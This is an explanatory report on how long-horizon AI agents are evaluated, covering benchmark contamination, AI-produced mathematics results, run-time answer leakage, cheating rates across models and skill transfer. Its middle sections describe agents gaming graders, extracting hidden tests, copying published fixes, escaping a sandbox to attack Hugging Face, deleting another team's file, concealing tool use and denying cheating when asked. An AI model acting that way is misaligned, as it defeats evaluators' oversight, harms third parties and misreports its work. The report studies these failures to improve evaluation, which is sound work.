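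Randomising part of a task doesn't stop a model from using remembered answers to the rest. If evaluators changed the price data in the kernel job for every run, an agent could still reuse a fast kernel it remembered. A model can also learn a test's template. After enough practice on *DreamBench-SWE*, it might learn to save every odd-looking string, which would raise its score without making it much better at remembering what matters in a real project.

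### Grading by behaviour in TensorBench

*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) protects against contamination through its grading, which accepts any solution that works. Nearly all of its 199 tasks ask an agent to add a feature to Scorch, an open-source framework for computing with large arrays of numbers. One task asks for a function that multiplies two mostly empty lists into a table. To pass a task, the agent's code must pass all of the project's existing tests, many of which use random inputs, and all of the tests the agent wrote for the new feature. With a limit of two hours per task, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code passed 64.8% of the tasks, and the weakest of the seven agents passed 22.1%.

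Yan and Kjolstad argue that grading by behaviour makes memorising a standard solution less worthwhile, but acknowledge that it does not eliminate contamination. The protection seems modest, because tests that let an original solution pass also let a remembered one pass. SWE-bench Verified also grades by running tests, and models still showed signs of remembering its fixes.

The results contain a little more evidence against memorisation. The two strongest agents passed 78 of the same tasks, and chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 76. We would expect more overlap if both had memorised the same solutions, although random variation between runs would also reduce it.

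A more serious limit is that the grading relies largely on the agent's own tests to check whether the new feature works. The existing tests show mainly that the agent hasn't broken anything. An agent that misunderstands the request can write tests with the same misunderstanding and pass. Yan and Kjolstad say that a pass should therefore not count as evidence that the feature is complete.

### Problems that only seem unsolved

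An unsolved problem has no solution to memorise, and if experts have tried it for years, it is probably hard as well. But a problem listed as unsolved may have a published solution that people have forgotten or overlooked. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that the model had found published solutions he had not known about.

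The website had other cases like this. According to Quanta Magazine, 111 problems on it changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and some of them had been solved years earlier.

Finding a paper that specialists have missed is useful, but it is very different from proving something new. A model might also have been trained on such a paper and present its proof as new. Anyone who claims that a solution is new therefore has to search the literature first. The claim is safest for problems that many specialists are working on, because one of them would probably know of an existing solution.

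### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Earlier mathematical demonstrations left the role of people and the number of failures unclear. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* (2026) describes the company's attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI judged at least five of the attempts probably correct, but its staff had interacted with the models manually. It had also believed a sixth was correct until experts commented on it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten more results, each produced for less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

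The next release did include such a number. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

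The model made progress on about 9% of the problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classes 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of all the problems attempted. This success rate is low, but mathematicians had failed to solve these problems.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million in total, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution.

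A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By October 10, another 14 had needed repairs. For 42% of the problems, the release included a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A reader of such a proof has to check only that the formal statement matches the original problem. This can be quick, since even the statement of one of the most important results, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, takes only nine lines.

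### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of a well-known conjecture by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis. It concerns quantum computers that answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of random bits. The probability that the computer answers yes is a polynomial in those bits. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if this polynomial has degree *d* and variance *v*, then some bit's influence on its value is at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, however long the string is.

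An ordinary computer can therefore read one influential bit after another until the remaining bits hardly matter. It can then predict the quantum computer's answer for most strings, so a quantum computer cannot answer such questions by reading exponentially less of the input than an ordinary computer.

PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running instances of a non-public Anthropic model, completed a proof on the third day of a run. Lean accepted the proof. PSI then gave the system related problems, and it improved the original result twice while working on them. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic未发布模型参与研究，实验室称3天证明量子计算重要猜想* (2026), AI models also wrote the first draft of the paper, which a PSI researcher reviewed.

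### Novelty, scaffold and length of work

PSI's proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is the strongest single piece of evidence for novelty. The conjecture had been open since 2008. Aaronson, who co-authored it, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that some specialists had built their whole research programmes around it, so a forgotten solution is very unlikely. A few of OpenAI's 372 problems might turn out to have forgotten solutions, as some Erdős problems did, but it is hard to believe that most of them do.

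A proof of a new theorem can use existing methods. PSI writes that its proof builds on earlier ideas, including work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite technique, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. The model had presumably learned the technique from published work. But choosing it for a distant problem and making the proof work is not the same as recalling an answer, and human mathematicians also build on published methods.

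OpenAI's release is better evidence about the scaffold. If one agent can solve a problem after one prompt, the problem does not require an elaborate research system. But a prompt can contain a hint, and OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. The zeta function result is an exception because it did not come from the company's standard procedure. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the experiment because the company has not released the model.

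PSI's result does not show how much the model contributed and how much the scaffold did. Aaronson does not know what the research system contributed, and he was surprised that the conjecture was missing from OpenAI's release because he thought the company had surely tried it. If it had, PSI's success could be due to a different model, a better scaffold, a longer run or luck.

The length of the work is hard to compare. OpenAI's three hours measure the computing used for an average result, while PSI's three days measure how long a run lasted, and many instances of the model may have worked in parallel. Neither figure measures how long a person would need. METR measures that by timing people who finish a task, but nobody had solved these problems. The years a problem stayed open can't be used instead, because they include long periods when few people were working on it. The results show that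 models can complete chains of reasoning that experts had tried and failed to complete, but they don't give a 50% time horizon in hours.

An ablation could still show how much PSI's research system contributed. PSI could give the same Anthropic model the conjecture in a minimal scaffold, with the same token budget, and run it several times. The proof is now public, so PSI would have to use a model whose training ended before November 2026 and run it without internet access.

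## Answers obtained during the test itself

Even when a task is new, an agent may get hold of the answer while working on it. An agent has more chances for this run-time leakage in long tasks because it takes more actions and usually has more tools.

Leakage takes a few forms. The agent may find a solution, for example by downloading the corrected version of the program it is supposed to repair. It may find the hidden tests, or data that the evaluators held back, and fit its work to them. Or it may interfere with the grading, so that the score no longer depends on the work. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) built a benchmark of machine learning tasks that distinguishes tampering with the grading from access to held-back data. Each run starts in a fresh workspace that records changes to the code and which files the agent opens.

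Models may pick up such habits in training. CAISI notes that reinforcement learning can lead a model to unintended solutions that earn a high reward, a problem known as reward hacking.

Evaluators who forbid internet access may still fail to prevent it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped a sandbox that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages to find ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

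### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but could not get a number it trusted. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in ReAct, its minimal scaffold. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

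The horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

An invented example shows how each rule can mislead. Suppose a model makes 100 runs on tasks of one length, with 40 honest successes, 20 honest failures and 40 runs in which it cheats. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% (40 out of 60) if those runs are left out. We would like to know how often the model would have succeeded if there had been no shortcut. With *h* honest successes and *c* cheating runs out of *n*, that rate lies somewhere between

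*h*/*n* and (*h* + *c*)/*n*

The true success rate lies between the rate with cheating counted as failure and the rate with cheating counted as success, because the model could have solved anywhere from none to all of the tasks it cheated on. Leaving those runs out gives the right rate only if the model would have solved those tasks as often as the rest, which is doubtful because a model seems more likely to cheat when it is stuck. If it could have solved only 10 of those 40 tasks, the true rate would be 50%, and leaving them out would overstate it by 17 points.

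Leaving out GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. This helps explain why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR had already warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two larger estimates come mostly from extending the fitted curve far beyond the tasks. The true horizon could also be below 11.3 hours, since any cheating that METR missed still counts as success.

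METR did not endorse any of the three numbers as a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

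METR's caution seems right, but the lowest estimate is still useful. It is the best available answer to the narrower question of what length of task this agent completes within the rules in this setup. A run that broke the rules is no use to someone who needs them followed, even if the model could have succeeded without breaking them.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. It also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information.

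### Closing the shortcut and running the task again

Evaluators can learn more about a suspect run by removing the shortcut and repeating the task. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison, made while repairing SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 public programming tasks. A leading model had copied the published solution verbatim from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those 351. Scoring all the copies as failures would therefore have greatly understated the model's ability, though scoring them all as successes would have overstated it. The comparison is still rough, because some of the 114 losses may be due to chance, as agents don't solve the same tasks every time, and some of the 237 solutions may have come from memory.

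In the new version, published in October 2026, a working agent can reach only the server that runs its model. When the network was still open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs, and in 25 of those it downloaded the project it was working on.

Dan and colleagues also changed where the grading happens. The original benchmark ran its tests in the environment the agent had just used, so anything the agent had altered there could affect the grade. Their own scripted agent got full marks without editing any of the project's source code. The new version saves the agent's changes to the project, applies them to a fresh copy in a clean container (an isolated environment the agent has never used) and runs the tests there. This exposed several agents that had faked a component they needed but could not download, because their work passed in the old environment and failed in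 the clean one. A fake inside the submitted changes would also be copied into the clean container, so Dan and colleagues search for those separately.

After audits by AI agents and 23 engineers, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, for a total of 480. The most common problems were faults in the grading setup (247 tasks) and tests for behaviour that the instructions never mentioned (141). To check a rewritten instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution wrote a program from the new text, and the program had to pass the hidden tests. The 480 tasks include many that needed only small repairs to the grading files, so the total does not necessarily conflict with OpenAI's earlier estimate that about 30% of tasks were broken.

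### Scores before and after the repairs

When the original benchmark came out, GPT-5 led with 23.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 followed with 23.1%, according to Scale Labs. On the new version, the 11 systems tested scored between 87.2% (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 99.4% (Claude Opus 5). The difference does not measure the effect of the repairs, because the newly tested models are much newer and most ran in different scaffolds. Dan and colleagues do not report totals for the same systems on the old version.

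Smaller comparisons show that repairs to the benchmark moved scores in both directions. Dan and colleagues report that, under the old grading, 44 runs by Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 failed because the agent had edited a file that the hidden tests also changed. None failed this way under the new grading. They also followed 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every system had failed 18 of these before the repair, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. In SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the same benchmark, blocking leaks lowered one model's score, turning 186 passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes.

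Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their changes do not address memorisation, because the fixes predate the models. Opus 5 could not download its solutions, but it may have recalled some of them, as models seem to have done on SWE-bench Verified.

### Passing the tests without doing the job

Even with clean grading, incorrect solutions can pass when the tests check too little. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to examine solutions that had already passed and write new tests for requirements they might violate. A new test counted only if the reference solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the task's text required the behaviour it checked. Of 4,487 passing runs on five coding benchmarks, 34.4% failed at least one of these tests, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

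Many of those agents had overlooked something, so 34.4% is not a cheating rate. The method also examines only passing runs, so it can only lower a score. The repairs to SWE-Bench Pro show that faulty tests also reject good work.

An agent sometimes passes good tests honestly without delivering what it was asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two commercial coding agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable library. The study's 222 tests had to operate the table through a demonstration app. In six runs without access to the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In 11 other runs, the agents could not read the tests but ran them as they worked, and passed 221 or 222.

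In seven of those 11 runs, however, some of the tested behaviour existed only in the demonstration app, and the matching part of the library was unused or missing. One agent delivered no library at all. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling the unused library code, which did not change the scores. They do not call it cheating, since the agents broke no rule about the tests. It matters just as much as cheating for a claim of autonomy, because the agents scored nearly perfectly without delivering the requested product.

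### How often different models cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, compares 20 models on how often they cheat during ordinary tasks. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 private scenarios. The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. One agent had to free space in a shared store of build files and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

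| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models is uncertain. Chance cannot explain the gap between them and the bottom two, however. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

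Nobody can use these rates to correct a score from another benchmark, because cheating depends on the opportunities and instructions in each test. Rates can also be very different in ordinary use. Transformer cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of its employees' coding tasks. That figure includes behaviour other than cheating, but it seems unlikely that anyone could have predicted it from METR's results.

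A very low rate could also mean that a model has learned to evade detection. METR wrote in June that, for this reason, it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer of these tendencies. Gray Swan's figures alone can't rule out evasion for the models at the top.

### How wording and teammates change the rate

Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't reliably prevent it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%.

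Eight models still passed by cheating under that prompt, and four models cheated more with the warnings than without them. Each model had only 23 runs per prompt, so some of these increases may be due to chance. The agents also shifted from searching the web to probing the test environment, so a prompt can change the kind of cheating as well as the amount.

Sometimes the rule itself is unclear. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that a test would measure its ability to play chess, and left a chess engine available. The model used the engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed it. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, it used the engine in none of five runs. The second test is very small, but the difference is too large to be chance. It is debatable whether the first 20 runs were cheating,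 since tools are arguably among the abilities of a model trained to use them, but the failure to disclose the engine is harder to excuse.

A scaffold that lets agents see each other's work can spread cheating among them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected it. When agents moved to a new problem with an empty shared record, the cheating rate was 70% among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record. One early cheat in a long project with many agents could therefore affect much of the later work, and removing it from the final product would not undo the effect.

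### Reading the transcripts

Evaluators usually look for cheating as METR does, by scanning transcripts automatically and having people check what the scan flags. They can't rely on asking the agent instead. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

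The human check removes false alarms but doesn't catch cheating that the scan missed. Suppose agents cheat in 100 of 1,000 runs, and the scan flags 80 of these along with 45 honest runs. People read the 125 flagged transcripts and clear the 45 honest ones, but the other 20 cheating runs are still counted as honest. To check for missed cases, evaluators can also read a random sample of the 875 unflagged runs. A sample of 100 would contain at least one of the 20 about nine times out of ten.

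How much a scan misses seems to depend on the kind of run. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared model judges with human review on programming problems. It found that the judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases and that extra hidden tests added very little. Long runs look much harder. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) reports that Meta assembled 169 research-agent runs containing cheating, which was real in 41 runs and inserted by the researchers in 128. The runs averaged 264 commands, of which typically only one was a cheat. Claude Opus 5 was best at identifying the exact commands, scoring 64.9 out of 100 on F1, a measure that falls with both missed cheats and false alarms. All but one of the other models scored below 53. A model loses points for flagging the right run but the wrong command, so these scores probably understate how useful such a scan is for choosing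 which runs people should read.

Planting shortcuts in tasks lets evaluators measure more directly how often reviewers miss cheating. Because people and model judges can both be unreliable, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. Comparing a reviewer's verdicts with the program's would show how many of these known cheats the reviewer catches, but agents may also find shortcuts that nobody planted.

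A low count of cheating is weak evidence that cheating is rare unless we know what share of cases the review catches. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of passes under the ordinary prompt, and cites two earlier audits of Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, that found it in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. The models, the counting rules and the thoroughness of the review all differed, and readers cannot tell how much each contributed to the gap.

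### What developers should publish

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues for the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, leakage checks and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. A demonstration of long-horizon autonomy needs at least as much, because a long run gives the system more chances to find an answer and is harder to review.

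Developers should first report which sites and files the agent could reach, what the prompt prohibited and where the grading took place. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* covers much of this in a few sentences, stating that the agent has no network access and that Epoch AI deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix. Developers should also say how they enforced the access rules, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be offline.

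A description of the review should state how many runs the scan flagged, how many of the flagged runs human reviewers confirmed, and what the reviewers found in a random sample of the unflagged runs. It should also define cheating and give examples of borderline cases.

The score should then be reported three ways, with suspect runs counted as failures, counted as successes, and excluded. If the three scores are close, cheating has little effect on the result. If they are as far apart as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, the developers need to close the shortcuts and repeat the affected tasks before they can say much about what the model can do.

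A single showcase run has no success rate to recalculate. If an agent delivered a trading program that ran thirty times faster, the agent's developers could publish the full transcript and have someone else time the program on a clean machine, using price data the agent had never seen.

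## Whether a model's skill carries over to new problem families and ordinary work

An agent can complete a task honestly, in a plain scaffold, without having seen the answer, and still be good at only one kind of work. To test whether its skill carries over, researchers have to give it tasks that differ from the ones it trained on. Success is stronger evidence of transfer when the tasks differ more.

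### Five distances from training

Suppose a developer has trained an agent on thousands of kernel-writing jobs. Researchers could test it at five distances from that training:

| Level | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New instance | the details | another trading program with a different slow function |
| New combination | the pairing of familiar parts | speeding up a program while converting its data files, after practising each separately |
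| Longer version | the number of steps | twelve slow functions that depend on one another |
| New family | the rules, structure or method | moving a live database to new software without losing records |
| New domain | the whole kind of work, with its tools and grading | planning a conference on a fixed budget |

This order reflects what looks similar to people, and models' scores don't always follow it. A longer version of a familiar task can be harder for a model than a task of the usual length from a new family.

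Bernat, Grard and colleagues (2026), in *MAGMA-Bench*, measured three of these levels in one experiment. A language model directs up to three simulated robots by calling ready-made skills such as taking an object or pressing a button. The tasks come from 12 families, including laundry, coffee-making and deliveries. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 261,646 examples from 11 of the families and left out the twelfth, Packaging. Before training, the model almost never completed a task. Afterwards it had these success rates:

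| Test | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| New instances | 38.2% | 35.1–41.4% |
| New combinations of familiar parts | 33.3% | 27.1–40.2% |
| Packaging (new family) | 24.0% | 17.9–31.4% |

The drop from new instances to new combinations could be chance. The drop to Packaging looks too large to be chance, although its 150 episodes are variants of only ten tasks and therefore provide less information than 150 separate tasks would.

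Packaging tasks also tend to be longer, and the trained model completed 73% of the shortest tasks but only 22% of the longest. At its average success rate for each length, it would have completed about 33% of Packaging tasks and about 36% of tasks in the other families. Length therefore explains only about 3 points of the gap. The rest may come from unfamiliarity, or Packaging may be a harder family.

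Testing on one held-out family cannot separate these explanations. Researchers could leave out each family in turn, or run a model without this training on all 12 to see whether it also does poorly on Packaging. Some of the 24% may also reflect the more basic skill of issuing valid commands rather than planning. Bernat and colleagues note that the training taught the model both, and all 12 families use the same kind of commands.

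### Why a random split is a weak test

Developers often test an agent on tasks they set aside at random before training. Suppose they have 1,000 tasks, 50 from each of 20 templates, and set aside 100. For each test task, the training set then has about 45 tasks from the same template. An agent that has learned the 20 templates will do well, but its score is weak evidence of how it would do on tasks from a new template.

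The test tasks also share their tools and grading program with the training tasks. If the grader accepts any spreadsheet with the right column headings, an agent that has learned to fill in the headings will pass the test tasks too. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) make this objection to random splits in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*. An early version of their training rewarded parts of a run separately, and the model learned to collect those rewards instead of finishing the task.

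A stronger test keeps whole templates out of training, along with their tools and graders where possible. Mehta and colleagues set aside 40 tasks from their own collection, and their model's success rate on these rose from 10% to 27.5% (from 4 tasks to 11). But they treat this only as a check that the training worked, and look for transfer on benchmarks that other people built.

### Training on three families and testing on eleven

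The clearest evidence about transfer comes from experiments where researchers choose the training families themselves. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) generates its tasks from mathematical problems, such as how much stock to order or which items to pack under a weight limit. A conventional program first solves each problem, then a language model turns it into a small simulated world with a story and at least ten tools. The problem's numbers are hidden, so the agent has to find them with the tools, and it has to make decisions it can't undo.

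Let *u* be the value the agent achieves, *u*₀ the value of a simple default strategy and *u** the best value possible with full information. The score is

(*u* − *u*₀) / (*u** − *u*₀)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Since an ordinary program computes both reference values, no model has to judge the result.

Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on three problem families and tested it on new tasks from those three and from eight others. The last column of the table below divides each gain by the gain on the training families.

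| Test tasks | Gain in score | Share retained |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks from the three training families | 0.56 | 100% |
| Unseen optimisation families | 0.63 | 113% |
| Distant families, one group | 0.24 | 43% |
| Distant families, another group | 0.16 | 29% |

The model kept less than half of its gain on the distant families, which have a different decision structure or limit how the agent can gather information.

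The share retained can mislead when the starting scores differ. Suppose training raises one family from 0.20 to 0.76 and another from 0.70 to 0.94. The second gain is 43% as large as the first, but it covers 80% of the possible improvement, compared with 70% for the first. Readers should therefore consider each family's starting score when interpreting the shares in the table.

Training seems to have mainly improved the model's ability to work through a problem step by step, which helps explain its gain on unseen optimisation families. Shen and colleagues gave it problems from five families in different forms. The untrained model already scored 0.962 when the prompt contained the whole problem and Python was available. It scored only 0.231 when it knew all the numbers but had to act step by step, and 0.204 when it also had to find the numbers. Training raised these last two scores to 0.875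 and 0.815.

So the model could already do the mathematics, and mainly learned to apply it over many steps. In one task with seven periods, the untrained model spent 27 of its 29 units of budget in the first three and scored 0. The trained model planned all seven periods together and scored 1. Planning this way helps in any family where early choices limit later ones, which may be why the model improved as much on the unseen optimisation families as on the training families.

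Shen and colleagues also tested the trained and untrained models on three external benchmarks. On ten groups of tests from BFCL V4, which measures the use of software tools, the average score rose from 61.3 to 64.1 with training. On TravelBench, the score for travel plan quality rose from 0.700 to 0.794. The largest gain was on E-Commerce Bench, in which an agent runs online shops for a simulated year. Over five runs, the trained model finished with 182,844 on average, which was 3.4 times as much as the untrained model. The untrained model also went bankrupt once. Each run took more than 1,100 turns, while the generated tasks average about 60.

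The shop result is impressive for such a long task, but the test is less independent than it looks because eight of the nine researchers also helped build E-Commerce Bench, and running a shop has a lot in common with the inventory problems among the eleven families. The small gain on BFCL V4 is probably a better guide to how much the training helps with unrelated work.

### New combinations and longer workflows

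In *CrossEnv*, Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested transfer closer to the training tasks. Their tasks link several simulated services. For example, an agent might book a flight and a hotel, then choose a restaurant that suits the arrival time and the hotel's location. The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, then tested them on pairs of services that had appeared together in training and on new pairs of familiar services. The table gives the gains in success rate in percentage points.

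| Model size (parameters) | Familiar pairs | New pairs | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 6.7 | 5.3 | 79% |
| 4 billion | 30.0 | 24.0 | 80% |
| 8 billion | 28.0 | 16.0 | 57% |

Most of the gain carried over to new pairs, but the largest model kept the smallest share of its gain. Its ability to read information from the services transferred better than its ability to leave them in the correct final state.

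Yu and colleagues also tested the models on workflows of 16–18 and 24–28 tool calls, although no training task needed more than 14. The two larger models passed more of the checks within each task as training progressed, but the smallest got worse on long tasks towards the end. However, an agent that passes nine out of ten checks on every task scores 90% without completing any of them. Yu and colleagues accept that their results do not show that the models can reliably complete much longer workflows.

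Training can also make a model worse at other tasks. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on one service at a time raised its score on a shopping benchmark from 1.7% to 6.7% but lowered its score on τ²-bench, a test of customer service, from 11.5% to 8.8%. Training it on linked services left the τ²-bench score unchanged.

Similarity between tasks is also hard to measure. Yu and colleagues sorted the external tasks by how closely their wording resembled the training tasks, and the most similar ones did not consistently show the largest gains. Wording is only a rough guide, since two tasks can both be about hotels but require different plans.

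### The same task in another form

A model can also fail on a task it has mastered when the prompt presents the same information differently. Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, trained models to process tables in a fixed sequence of steps, such as sorting and filtering. At each step, the model chooses between two commands. The prompt gives either a full view, which shows the contents of every table made so far, or a compact view, which shows the contents of only the tables needed for the correct next step and lists the others by name.

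Nie and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 16-step tasks in the compact view. It then completed 50 out of 50 new tasks in the compact view but 0 out of 50 in the full view. They repeated the training with three random seeds and got the same result each time. The tasks and tools were identical in both views, so it would be wrong to conclude from the failures in the full view that the model had never learned the steps.

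The effect also helps explain a failure on longer tasks. A model trained on four-step tasks in the full view completed all 20 four-step tasks, 5 of 20 eight-step tasks and none of the 20 sixteen-step tasks. From the fifth step of the sixteen-step tasks, it chose the right command about half the time, no better than chance. But when the same model got the compact view, it completed 18 of the 20 sixteen-step tasks. The growing amount of text seems to have caused the failure more than the number of steps did.

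The compact view reveals part of the answer because it shows only the tables that the next step needs. Nie and colleagues therefore built another set of tasks in which both commands used the same table, so the view gave no hint. Models trained in the compact view again did well in that view and poorly in the full view.

It is unclear how common this problem is. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, a larger model trained on a compact view chose better actions under both views. A 27-billion-parameter model also completed 16 of the 20 long table tasks in the full view without special training. The total failures may therefore be typical of small models after narrow training. Still, a new scaffold often changes how information appears, so a low score in a new setting can result from the display as well as the task.

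### From office work to programming

Mehta and colleagues tested transfer over a greater distance. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model, on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars and similar tools, with no software engineering. A successful run typically took 30 to 40 turns. They then compared the model before and after training on five external benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Before | After | Gain in points |
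|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon | office and everyday tools | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 |
| τ²-Bench | customer service | 54.8% | 60.1% | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 | calling software tools | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software engineering | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | command-line work | 44.9% | 47.7% | 2.8 |

No external score influenced the rewards, the training settings, the choice of the final version or the decision to stop. Toolathlon is a partial exception because its leaderboard helped the researchers choose the starting model, and their training tasks reused some of its tools. It is therefore not surprising that the largest gain was on Toolathlon.

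The 5.8-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro is the best evidence of transfer to a new domain. The model solved about 42 more of the 731 tasks, more than we would expect from chance differences between runs. A gain of 2.8 points is only two or three tasks on a set of about 90, the size of a later version of Terminal-Bench 2.

The trained model also worked differently on SWE-Bench Pro. It ran formal tests in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%, and added 112 lines of code on average instead of 416. These habits look useful in many domains. In one office task, the untrained model wrote a partial list of 44 books, read the list back and declared the whole catalogue complete. Checking work against the original source would prevent this mistake and many programming errors.

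But Mehta and colleagues trained the model only once at this scale, which they acknowledge is a serious limit. Testing it on more tasks would make the scores more precise but wouldn't show how much another training run would differ. The five positive results are also weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because they all come from the same trained model and the benchmarks test overlapping skills.

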